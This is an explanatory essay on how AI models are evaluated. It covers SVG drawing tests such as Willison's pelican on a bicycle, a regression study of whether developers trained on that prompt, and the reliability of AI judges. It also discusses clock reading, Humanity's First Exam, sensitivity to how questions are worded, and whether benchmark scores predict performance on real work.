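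Image generators have almost the opposite strengths. They learn from huge collections of pictures and produce pixels directly, so a pelican is easy for them. But when Chen and colleagues asked for a regular octagon, the image generator Qwen-Image failed to draw a clean one, while a language model calculated the positions of the corners and drew it exactly. A beautiful pelican from an image generator is therefore no evidence of whether a language model could draw the same bird using coordinates.

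An agent that can view and revise its drawing also faces a different task, because it needs to recognize mistakes but doesn't have to foresee them all. As with the ARC-AGI games, the harness can change what the test measures, though it may not always change the results much. *PainterBench* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna draw over several rounds with drawing tools, then repeated the test with SVG code. The SVG drawings took fewer rounds and scored 0.07 higher for both creativity and recognizability, a small difference compared with the 0.46 range in average scores across models.

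### The unicorn

Drawing in code first attracted wide attention as a test of general intelligence in 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific papers. This version couldn't process images, yet it produced a crude but recognizable unicorn from simple shapes. They repeated the prompt over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the unicorns became more detailed.

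GPT-4 might have copied its unicorn drawings from its training data. To test this, Bubeck and colleagues altered the code for one of the drawings, deleted the horn, and asked the model to put it back. It put the horn on the head. To do that, it had to identify which shape was the head, which is hard to explain by copying.

Bubeck and colleagues presented the unicorn alongside results in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and argued that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. The horn experiment supports the narrower claim that the model could connect the parts of an animal with positions in code. A few drawings from one model can't show how drawing ability relates to other abilities. That would require scoring drawings from many models.

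### The pelican

Willison began collecting such drawings in October 2024, in a blog post called *Pelicans on a bicycle*. He gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose this prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file was in the training data. The early results were poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew one bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle, and the pelican's beak looked like a banana.

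By the time of his June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison had about 30 pelican drawings and wanted to rank them. He wrote a program that showed two of them side by side to GPT-4.1 Mini and asked it to pick the better one and give a reason. He ran 500 comparisons for 18 cents, then turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

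In the usual version of Elo, the expected chance that drawing A beats drawing B depends on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A drawing rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the result was a surprise. With a common setting, the higher-rated drawing in this example would gain about 8 points for winning, and the lower-rated one would gain about 24. After enough comparisons, the ratings settle into an order, even if some pairs are never compared directly.

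Versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out near the top, and Willison thought the judge's choices were pretty good. With 500 comparisons and 30 drawings, each drawing appeared in about 33 comparisons, so the margin of error on its win rate could be as large as 17 percentage points. More comparisons would shrink this margin, but they would only rank those particular drawings more precisely. A model that drew a good pelican once might draw a bad one the next time, and only more drawings from it would show this. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, the conference organizers' summary of the talk, also warns that the ranking depends on the judge and on which pairs it compared.

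Willison later wrote that the test had begun as a joke about how absurdly hard it is to compare models, but that for the first year the drawings had "a surprising correlation" with how good the models were. This was his impression rather than a calculated correlation, and there were exceptions even then. OpenAI's o1-pro was one of the most expensive models available, but in the talk he called its pelican, which cost 88 cents, "a bit crap". Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn a much better one for about 4.5 cents.

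We would expect some correlation anyway, because newer models were doing better at almost everything in 2025.

### "Mostly severed"

The exceptions became more serious as the drawings improved. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison recalls that Gemini 3 drew the best pelican among the leading models of November 2025, but that most practitioners thought Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model for the next couple of months. In April 2026, a 20.9-gigabyte Qwen model running on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. He concluded that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits".

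In July, in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026), he wrote that the connection between pelican quality and model quality had been "mostly severed". His main example was GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese company. GLM-5.2 drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he didn't think it was as good a model as Fable. He told readers not to use pelicans to compare models.

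Willison thinks the test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't involve tools or long conversations. In 2024, people mostly wanted a good answer to a single prompt. By 2026, they were judging models by whether they could work for hours without losing track of the task, which can't be judged from one short piece of code.

The test has also become too easy in one respect. By the autumn of 2026, most new models from large developers could draw a recognizable pelican on a recognizable bicycle, so comparisons depended on details and taste. Fable 5.1's best pelican had its feet on the pedals and a fish in a basket, but Willison found it less stylish than one by Gemini 3.7 Flash, though he noted that he hadn't asked for style.

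Effort settings also complicate comparisons between companies. At its lowest setting, Fable 5.1 wrote about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), which cost 10 cents, and drew a plain bird. At its highest, it wrote 65,927 tokens, which cost $3.30, and drew the best pelican Willison had seen from any Anthropic model. A gap of that size between two companies' pelicans may therefore only reflect how long each model worked.

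A failure can be just as misleading. In November 2026, Willison found that Fable 5.2, then first on the Artificial Analysis index, returned no picture at its highest setting because it had used up its limit of 128,000 tokens on reasoning. One setting lower, it drew a good pelican. Someone who had tried only the highest setting might have concluded that the model couldn't draw.

Willison still runs the test because it makes him try every model, and because one cheap prompt can reveal other things about a model. Kimi K3 used 13,241 reasoning tokens to produce 3,417 tokens of output, which showed that it would be expensive to run. His one-line prompt also came to 95 tokens, compared with 10 on OpenAI's models, so he inferred that the developer was adding hidden instructions.

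The drawing is still a useful check of whether a small model that runs on a laptop can write valid SVG and has a basic grasp of geometry. *SVGauge* (2025) collected human ratings of drawings by eight models and found that the smaller ones often struggled to produce even a basic SVG file.

Willison also finds comparisons within a model family more informative. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon, he judged its pelicans better than those of Gemini 4 Hydrogen and worse than those of Gemini 4 Carbon. On the Artificial Analysis index, Neon scored 61, Hydrogen 54 and Carbon 60. His ranking matched the index in placing Hydrogen last, but it separated Neon and Carbon, which the index puts almost level. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so differences between their drawings are less likely to come from one developer caring more about SVG than another.

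### Did developers train on pelicans?

The link may also have weakened because some developers trained their models to pass the test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argued that he would catch them. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other animals on other vehicles, and worse drawings would reveal the training. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said the company did not optimize for SVG art.

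This check would miss a developer that trained on many animals and many vehicles. In February 2026, Google's Jeff Dean posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. Willison says Google is the only company where he knows staff have worked specifically on SVG.

Willison had made only spot checks before July 2026, when the data scientist Dylan Castillo ran a proper experiment, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026). Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to get 48 prompts. He gave each prompt three times to seven models, four of them American (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). The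 resulting 1,008 drawings cost about $80.

GPT-5.6 Luna rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle, and whether the action made sense, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 pairs. These rankings are weak evidence against special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw and might have ranked last without such training.

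To adjust for difficulty, he fitted a regression that divides each score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{lab} + \text{pair} + P_{\text{lab}} + B_{\text{lab}} + C_{\text{lab}} + \text{error}.$$

The first term measures how well a developer's model draws in general, and the second measures how well models do on that pair of animal and vehicle. $P$ is a developer's extra score on drawings of pelicans, and $B$ is the same for bicycles. $C$ applies only to pelicans on bicycles and measures any extra score that $P$ and $B$ don't explain.

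Suppose the average model scores 3.5 on a pelican on a bicycle, and one developer's model usually scores 0.2 above average. We would expect it to score 3.7. If it scores 4.2, we use the regression to check whether the model also scores higher than expected on its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles. If it doesn't, we attribute the additional 0.5 to $C$, and training on the famous prompt becomes a plausible explanation.

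| Extra score | Results across the seven developers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | −0.11 to +0.14 | None (smallest p-value 0.25) |
| Any animal on a bicycle | −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash | Only Gemini (p = 0.022) |
| Pelicans on bicycles in particular | Highest is +0.35 for GLM-5.2 | None (p = 0.12 for GLM-5.2) |

Gemini's result for bicycles is probably due to chance. Castillo ran 21 tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one of them should come out significant even if no developer did anything unusual. Correcting for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is far above that.

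GLM-5.2's result is more interesting because this model's pelican led Willison to say that the link was mostly severed. An extra 0.35 would be a large boost if it were real, but it rests on only three of the model's drawings of a pelican on a bicycle and could easily be luck.

He also checked whether the scenes looked memorized. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other pair. However, 81% of all the drawings with bicycles faced right, as did 78% of those with pelicans, and three other pairs faced right at least 90% of the time. Some details recurred in the scenes of pelicans on bicycles, but every other pair also had recurring details, even though nobody suspects developers of training on those pairs. For example, every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun.

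The experiment can rule out only a large effect. Castillo puts the average margin of error at about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale, so a developer could have improved its drawings of pelicans on bicycles by half a point without the experiment detecting it. Halving the margin would take about four times as many drawings, which would cost roughly $320 at the same prices.

The regression also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained equally on pelicans on bicycles, the improvement would be counted as part of how easy that pair is to draw. And it can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, because drawings of every animal on every vehicle would improve together. Castillo acknowledges this last limit and thinks general SVG training is the more plausible explanation.

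Willison called the experiment excellent. Others can extend it with prompts that developers are less likely to have anticipated. Tom Gally's *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026) lists thirty such prompts, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer, and shows how models from 2025 and 2026 drew some of them. It doesn't score the drawings, but someone could run the same regression on them.

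### What training on SVG can do

Two studies show how much general SVG training could raise a model's drawing scores. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model that could barely draw, by giving it captions to illustrate. A program rendered each drawing, a vision model measured how well it matched the caption, and the training rewarded better matches. The training didn't require any examples of good SVG code. The model's score for combining objects correctly rose from 8.8 to 60.8, higher than GPT-4o (48.3), o1 (46.7) and DeepSeek-R1 (57.4).

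Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in *VectorGym*, which tests models on drawing from a description, drawing from a rough sketch, editing an SVG file, and describing one. After two days of training on a single computer with eight graphics chips, the model's overall score rose from 58.7 to 66.1, higher than GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

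Two days of practice with drawings is coaching in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, and it matters whether the practice improves anything besides the test score. It is very unlikely to have made a small model as capable as GPT-4o at law or programming. A developer can therefore make drawing a poor sign of general ability with little training, even if none of the training drawings show a pelican.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe SVG drawing as a reliable indicator of broader competence, because the order of models on their benchmark matches the models' reputations, especially for programming. In their example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking comes first, followed by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the untrained Qwen model. That order is plausible, but five models of such different strength would rank in much the same way on almost any test. In the full table, o1 is also slightly below GPT-4o,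 though o1 did better on most reasoning tests. Their own trained model is the clearest counterexample, since a ranking by drawing would put it above the three larger models it beat.

Models that draw well also seem to do well on closely related tasks. *VectorGym* reports an AI judge's scores for eleven models on two tasks, drawing from a description and describing an SVG file. The paper doesn't give the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, but it works out to about 0.75. This is close to the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found across very different benchmarks, so it's no evidence that drawing is an especially good sign of ability.

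The best model also depends on the task. In Rodriguez and colleagues' results, GPT-5.1 scored highest at drawing from a description (93.0 from the AI judge), and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at drawing from sketches (72.2). *SVGenius* (2025), which tested 22 models, found that GPT-4o was best at generating pictures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at answering questions about SVG code and fixing bugs in it. Specialized drawing systems did well on the kind of picture they were built for and badly on other tasks. A single drawing prompt therefore tests only part of a model's skill with SVG.

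### Can an AI judge a drawing?

Willison's ranking and Castillo's experiment each relied on one AI judge. The closest study of such judges is *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which people compared pairs of drawings made from the same prompt and chose the one that followed the prompt more closely, regardless of polish. Three people judged each pair, and the majority usually decided the final verdict. On the final set of 1,327 pairs, an individual's vote matched that verdict 87.5% of the time, so even people disagree fairly often.

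An AI judge with 122 billion parameters rated each drawing separately from 1 to 5. It gave the drawing people preferred a higher rating in 75.4% of pairs, a lower rating in 6.7%, and the same rating as the other drawing in 17.9%. Its scale was too coarse to separate many close pairs. Willison's method of showing the judge both drawings together avoids most ties, but the judge may prefer whichever drawing is on the left. A tester can check for this by showing each pair again with the sides swapped.

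Older automatic measures have a worse problem. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, agreed with people on 76.9% of the pairs. But Liang and colleagues built other pairs in which only one thing was wrong. When the mistake was in how the objects were arranged, CLIP chose the right picture only 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Such a measure could score a pelican standing beside a bicycle as highly as one riding it.

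Breaking the prompt into yes-or-no questions gave better results. For the pelican, these might include whether there is a pedal and whether a foot is on it. A vision model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and a low score on one question reduces the scores of any questions that depend on it. If the foot question scores 0.8 but the pedal scores only 0.2, the foot's score is multiplied by (1 + 0.2)/2 and falls to 0.48. The drawing with the higher average score was the one people chose in 89.8% of pairs. The individual scores also show which part of a drawing is wrong, which a single rating can't do.

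Mistakes by strong models are the hardest to catch. In 31 pairs, people judged the drawing by Claude Opus 4.6 less faithful than the other. The AI judge agreed in only 6, rated the drawings equally in 21, and preferred Claude's in 4. The question-based method agreed with people in 16. Liang and colleagues suggest that the AI judge might prefer the style of stronger models, although the mistakes in these pairs may also have been subtler. Rodriguez and colleagues also found in *VectorGym* that AI judges were more generous than people and tended to give middling scores when uncertain.

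*RULER* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its AI judge's scores for 900 drawings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human scores, compared with 0.55 for CLIP. But the drawings came from two small Qwen models and Claude Opus 4.6, and agreeing on a ranking is easier when some drawings are much better than others.

A biased judge would distort Willison's ranking more than Castillo's experiment. If the judge favors one company's gradients and tidy backgrounds, that company's drawing will rise in an Elo table. In the experiment, the same bias would raise the company's scores on all 48 pairs and leave its extra score on pelicans unchanged. A judge that often misses mistakes would make both less reliable, because it would distinguish less clearly between good and bad drawings.

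### How well people draw bicycles

People who mock a model's drawing might not do better themselves. In his 2025 talk, Willison told his audience to try drawing a bicycle and predicted that most would fail because they wouldn't remember how the frame's triangles fit together.

In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She ignored wobbly lines and counted only mistakes that would stop a bicycle from working properly. Some people joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible. Many ran the chain around both wheels. She also asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures.

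| Group | Number of people | At least one mistake in drawing | At least one mistake in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The hint about how a bicycle works probably didn't cause people to make more errors. Lawson attributes most of the increase in errors to differences between the two groups. Nearly all the participants who rarely or never cycled had once learned to ride, and almost half of them owned a bicycle.

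Whether drawing a bicycle is a basic task depends on the standard. Drawing one that would work is hard for about half of non-experts, even when the wheels are already drawn. Many people get the frame wrong, so it would be odd to treat that mistake alone as proof that a model lacks general intelligence. But most people could probably draw a recognizable bicycle and would be unlikely to leave the rider's legs floating in the air, so failures of that kind are more informative about a model's ability.

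Castillo's judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycles. This figure isn't comparable with the human results, which sound better, because the judge also looked for seats, handlebars and matching wheels, the models had to draw everything from scratch, and the people could see what they were drawing. A fairer comparison would have people type coordinates for a whole bicycle without looking at the result, and most would probably do very badly.

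People and models may also fail for different reasons. Lawson's participants made almost as many mistakes when choosing pictures as when drawing, so their main problem was not knowing how a bicycle fits together. A model's training data includes many descriptions of bicycles, so it may be able to describe the structure correctly. Testers can check by asking in words which parts the chain connects. If the model answers that it connects the pedals and the back wheel, but draws it around both wheels, the problem is in converting that information into coordinates.

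## Simple tasks that capable models fail

Most adults find it easy to read a clock, but in September 2025 the best of eleven leading models read fewer than one clock in seven correctly. A model's failure to draw a working bicycle is harder to interpret, because about half of non-experts can't draw one either.

A capable model can be strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. Researchers often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" of AI. People still make large claims about uneven models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

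### Clock faces

*AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that Alek Safar, who created the clock test, ClockBench, showed 180 clock faces to the eleven models and to five people. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the test-taker must first decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if it does, report the hours, minutes, seconds and any date on the dial. Further questions ask the test-taker to add or subtract time, turn one of the hands, and convert the time to other time zones. These questions help locate a failure, because a model that converts time zones correctly but misreads the dial has trouble with seeing rather than arithmetic.

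The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports the first results for reading analogue clocks. People read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3% and GPT-5 8.4%, even though Safar allowed larger errors on clocks with only an hour hand. By April 2026, the best score was GPT-5.4's 50.6%, according to Stanford's AI Index (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*). Illingworth gives the best score in September as 66.7%.

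So clock reading wasn't solved by then, but the gap between people and the best model had shrunk from 76 points to 22 in a year. These figures are only roughly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9% on a later version of the leaderboard, up from 13.3% at launch, which suggests that the test or the scoring changed. The human baseline is also rough because it comes from only five people.

IPTC, a research center at the Technical University of Madrid, divides clock reading into three steps: finding the hands, judging where they point, and turning their positions into a time (IPTC, 2026). A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. For example, a model that confuses the two hands at 2:35 will report about 7:13.

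More reasoning didn't seem to help. The Decoder reports that changing the models' reasoning budgets made little difference at launch. On the later leaderboard, the "Instruct" version of a large Qwen model scored 39.4% and the "Thinking" version 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The versions differ in training as well as in how long they reason, so these scores don't show that reasoning itself caused the drop. A model that has misjudged where a hand points can't easily correct the mistake by reasoning longer.

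### Easy questions, asked more than once

Google DeepMind released a broader test of simple tasks on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 text and image prompts, which fall into 20 categories. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the color of the third letter of each word.

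*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of prompts, each with one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On the usual measure, accuracy on a single try, the top five scored 96% to 98%. When a model had to be right every time across a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

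Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each answer, and its mistakes are scattered at random, then

$$P(\text{all four right}) = p^4, \qquad P(\text{at least one right}) = 1 - (1-p)^4.$$

With $p = 0.98$, the model gets all four right 92% of the time, which is almost exactly Astra's score. The lower score is therefore not evidence of a second weakness beyond the 2% error rate. People also make slips, and a person who misread one picture in fifty would do no better than Astra.

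The stricter score is still useful because someone who relies on a model will ask it many questions. It also gives some indication of whether a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few families. If Astra's mistakes had all fallen in a few families that it could never solve, its family score would have stayed close to 98%. Each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family.

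Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps far less with images than with text and symbols. This fits the results for clocks.

### Rewording a problem or changing its numbers

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* belong to an older type of test, in which researchers change a problem without changing the skill it requires. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the grade-school problems in GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to problems, which lowered scores by up to 65%. For example, one problem mentions that five of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

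If the new versions are no harder, a fall like this shows that the original score was inflated. The model may have memorized answers, as happens with contamination, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as using every number in the question.

The strongest models no longer have much trouble with changes to problems this easy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the rewritten GSM8K problems in *VeRA* than on the originals. Changes still cause trouble on harder tasks, as *Schrödinger's Code Repository* showed with disguised coding tasks.

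An unchanged average can also hide inconsistency. If a model scores 80% on both the original and the reworded questions, and its mistakes on the two sets are unrelated, it gets both versions of a question right only 64% of the time. To detect this, a test has to compare the model's answers to both versions of each question. AA-Symmetry, a test of this kind in Artificial Analysis's index of decision-making models, checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded, or when the question is negated.

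Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why most benchmarks miss the effect of wording. They represent a model's result on question *i* as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The terms in between are shifts caused by the phrasing, the model's settings and the context. If testers asked each question in many natural phrasings, the shifts due to phrasing might average out. But a benchmark normally uses a single phrasing for each question, so the score mixes the model's ability with the effects of one person's choice of words.

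### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

In 2024, people noticed that leading chatbots often gave the wrong answer when asked how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry". The mistake may come from how language models receive text rather than from an inability to count to three. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, and gives the model a number for each one. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three such numbers, so to count the letters, the model has to use what it has learned about how each token is spelled.

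To find out whether the model can count, a tester can put spaces between the letters, so that each one usually becomes a separate token. If the model now gets the right answer, it could count all along and the tokens were the obstacle. The general method is to keep the task the same and change one possible obstacle at a time:

| Change to the test | Likely obstacle if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|
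| Put spaces between the letters of a word | Tokenization |
| Give the angles of a clock's hands as numbers | Seeing the hands |
| Let the model write out its steps | Having to answer at once |
| Ask the same thing in other words | The phrasing |

In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning fixed many mistakes on text and symbols, which suggests that the models probably had the abilities those questions required but weren't using them. It fixed far fewer mistakes on images, which may reflect a real gap in perception.

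Performance on the reverse task, drawing clocks, can depend heavily on the input. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image generators for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Twenty current models got all three right in 34% of images when the prompt gave the times in digits. Describing the position of each hand in words didn't help (30%), but adding a drawing of a reference dial raised the figure to 75%. A test that used only digits would have badly underestimated what the models could draw.

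Help can also give away part of the answer. A model that succeeds with a reference drawing may be copying from it, so the 75% doesn't show that the model could work out the positions of the hands itself. The safest changes, such as putting spaces between letters, remove an obstacle without adding information about the answer.

Jo and Wilson borrow two terms from educational testing for misleading answers. A *slip* is a wrong answer from a test-taker who has the skill, and a *guess* is a right answer from one who doesn't. Suppose a model with the skill slips 5% of the time, and a model without it guesses right half the time on a yes-or-no question. If we start with a 50% probability that a model has the skill, one right answer raises it to only 66%. Four right answers to different versions of the question raise it to 93%.

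If slips are random, one wrong answer lowers the probability to 9%, so failures are much more informative than successes. But Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' mistakes often aren't random. A model that can count may still fail ten times out of ten in the same format if the tokens hide the letters. In that case, we learn very little by repeating the question and much more by changing the format.

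People make the opposite mistake when they credit a model with an ability after one lucky success. Clocks in advertisements almost always show 10:10, and image generators have learned this pattern. When Cazzaniga didn't specify a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. A tester who asked for ten past ten would often get a correct image even if the request had no effect on the time shown.

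This error can be large. One of the weaker models in *Humanity's First Exam* was right every time in only 18.6% of families, but right at least once in more than 98%. By the formulas above, a model that is right about 66% of the time would produce both figures. If one success were enough to prove an ability, the weaker model would look almost as good as Astra.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

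Most people learn about these weaknesses from screenshots, usually posted by people who went looking for failures. The number of failures in circulation therefore depends on how many people are looking as well as on how often the model fails. If users ask a model ten million simple questions and it gets one in a thousand wrong, there will be 10,000 failures. If the next version is ten times as reliable, there will still be 1,000, more than enough for examples to keep circulating on social media.

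Many of these failures also disappear on a second try. If a model has a 98% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will miss about 20 of them. Someone could post those 20 as things the model can't do, but if asked again, the model would probably get 19 or 20 of them right. A screenshot shows only that a model failed once. Showing a gap in its abilities takes repeated attempts, and showing how common such gaps are also takes a fair sample of questions.

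Researchers can get a fair sample by choosing questions before they see any answers and for reasons unrelated to how models do. Few tests of simple tasks fully meet this standard. Kelly and colleagues selected their original prompts partly for "Shock Value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would be surprising. Their scores therefore may not match how often models fail at what people ordinarily ask. The next additions may be even less representative. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that still defeat leading models.

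A test made only of tasks that models fail would start with very low scores, whatever the models' general level. According to the University of Sydney (2026), this is why scores on Humanity's Last Exam were very low at first, even though models already scored above 90% on popular tests when it came out.

Famous failures are also poor tests of later models, because the training data probably includes the right answers. A model that correctly counts the r's in "strawberry" may still miscount the letters in a word that is rarely used as a test.

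### A weakness in judgment

The tasks described so far have answers that anyone can check. Models may also have gaps in judgment, which are harder to demonstrate because people often disagree about the right answer.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt very confident.

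Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favorite in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and that the other models were not clearly better than guessing. Those models included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general work as agents.

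Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two newer models scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. Guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly under 50% could be bad luck. Only a score below about 40% would suggest that a model tended to prefer the proposals researchers disliked.

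The human figure of 77% reflects how well researchers do on the clearest cases after discussing them. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among those who felt strongly confident, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in scores. The models had no such discussion, and one reader who commented on *TASTE* online also objected that Fable used very few tokens and couldn't search the web. The models may therefore have an ability that they didn't show in this test but would show under better conditions.

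There is some evidence for this. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how closely each proposal addressed it. A better prompt might correct that. A model may also sometimes be right when it disagrees with the researchers, since the answer key records their preferences and nobody has carried out the projects to see which succeed.

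Even so, these results differ sharply from those on other research tasks. In another Anthropic study, AI agents developed methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behavior in models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to work on the same problems, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents could measure whether a method worked and try again. A model judging a proposal gets no such feedback, so its advantage in speed and persistence helps much less.

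This gap may last longer than trouble with clocks or puzzles, because developers can train models on clocks and puzzles using answers that a program can check. But such forecasts have a poor record. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines in an unfamiliar game, but GPT-6 Astra overtook people within six months.

Users report similar trouble with judgment in everyday work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and concluded that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how often this happens. Users can get around the problem by specifying the task in detail, but then they are supplying the judgment the model lacks.

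## Whether scores predict performance on real work

Users can report that a model misjudged what they wanted, but these reports don't show whether they could have expected this from its benchmark scores. To find out, someone has to measure the model's performance on real work separately and compare it with the scores.

To test whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work, a software company could give eight models the same 50 customer requests. Engineers who don't know which model wrote each solution would decide whether to use it, and the company would compare the share of each model's solutions they use with that model's benchmark score. The engineers shouldn't rely on the benchmark's own tests, because any fault in those tests would then make the score look more predictive than it is. The company should also estimate the relationship between score and use from some of the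 models and check whether it holds for the others. All the models should be about the same age, so that release date doesn't explain the result.

Benchmark scores can predict how models will rank on real work without predicting how well any of them will do. If three models score 80%, 60% and 40% on a benchmark, and engineers use 40%, 30% and 20% of the models' solutions at work, the scores correlate perfectly with the rates of use. But someone who took the 80% as the chance of getting a usable solution would expect twice as many as the model delivers. The ranking is enough for a company choosing between models, but a company that wants to stop checking a model's work needs to know how often its solutions are usable.

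Few researchers have tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work. Only 23 of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared scores with results from a setting closer to real use. Alaa and colleagues made this comparison in medicine and found that exam scores predicted neither how models ranked on hospital records nor how well they performed. Most of the evidence comes instead from tests that imitate work and from studies of people who use AI in their jobs.

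### Two tests built from paid work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. An accountant's task might be to produce a spreadsheet and a memo from a folder of records. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge one better or the two about equal. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

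Because ties count toward the model's score, a model that scores 50% with any ties lost more comparisons to the experts than it won. If judges prefer the model in 40% of comparisons, prefer the expert in 40%, and call the rest ties, the two are level but the model scores 60%. The judges agreed with each other only about 71% of the time.

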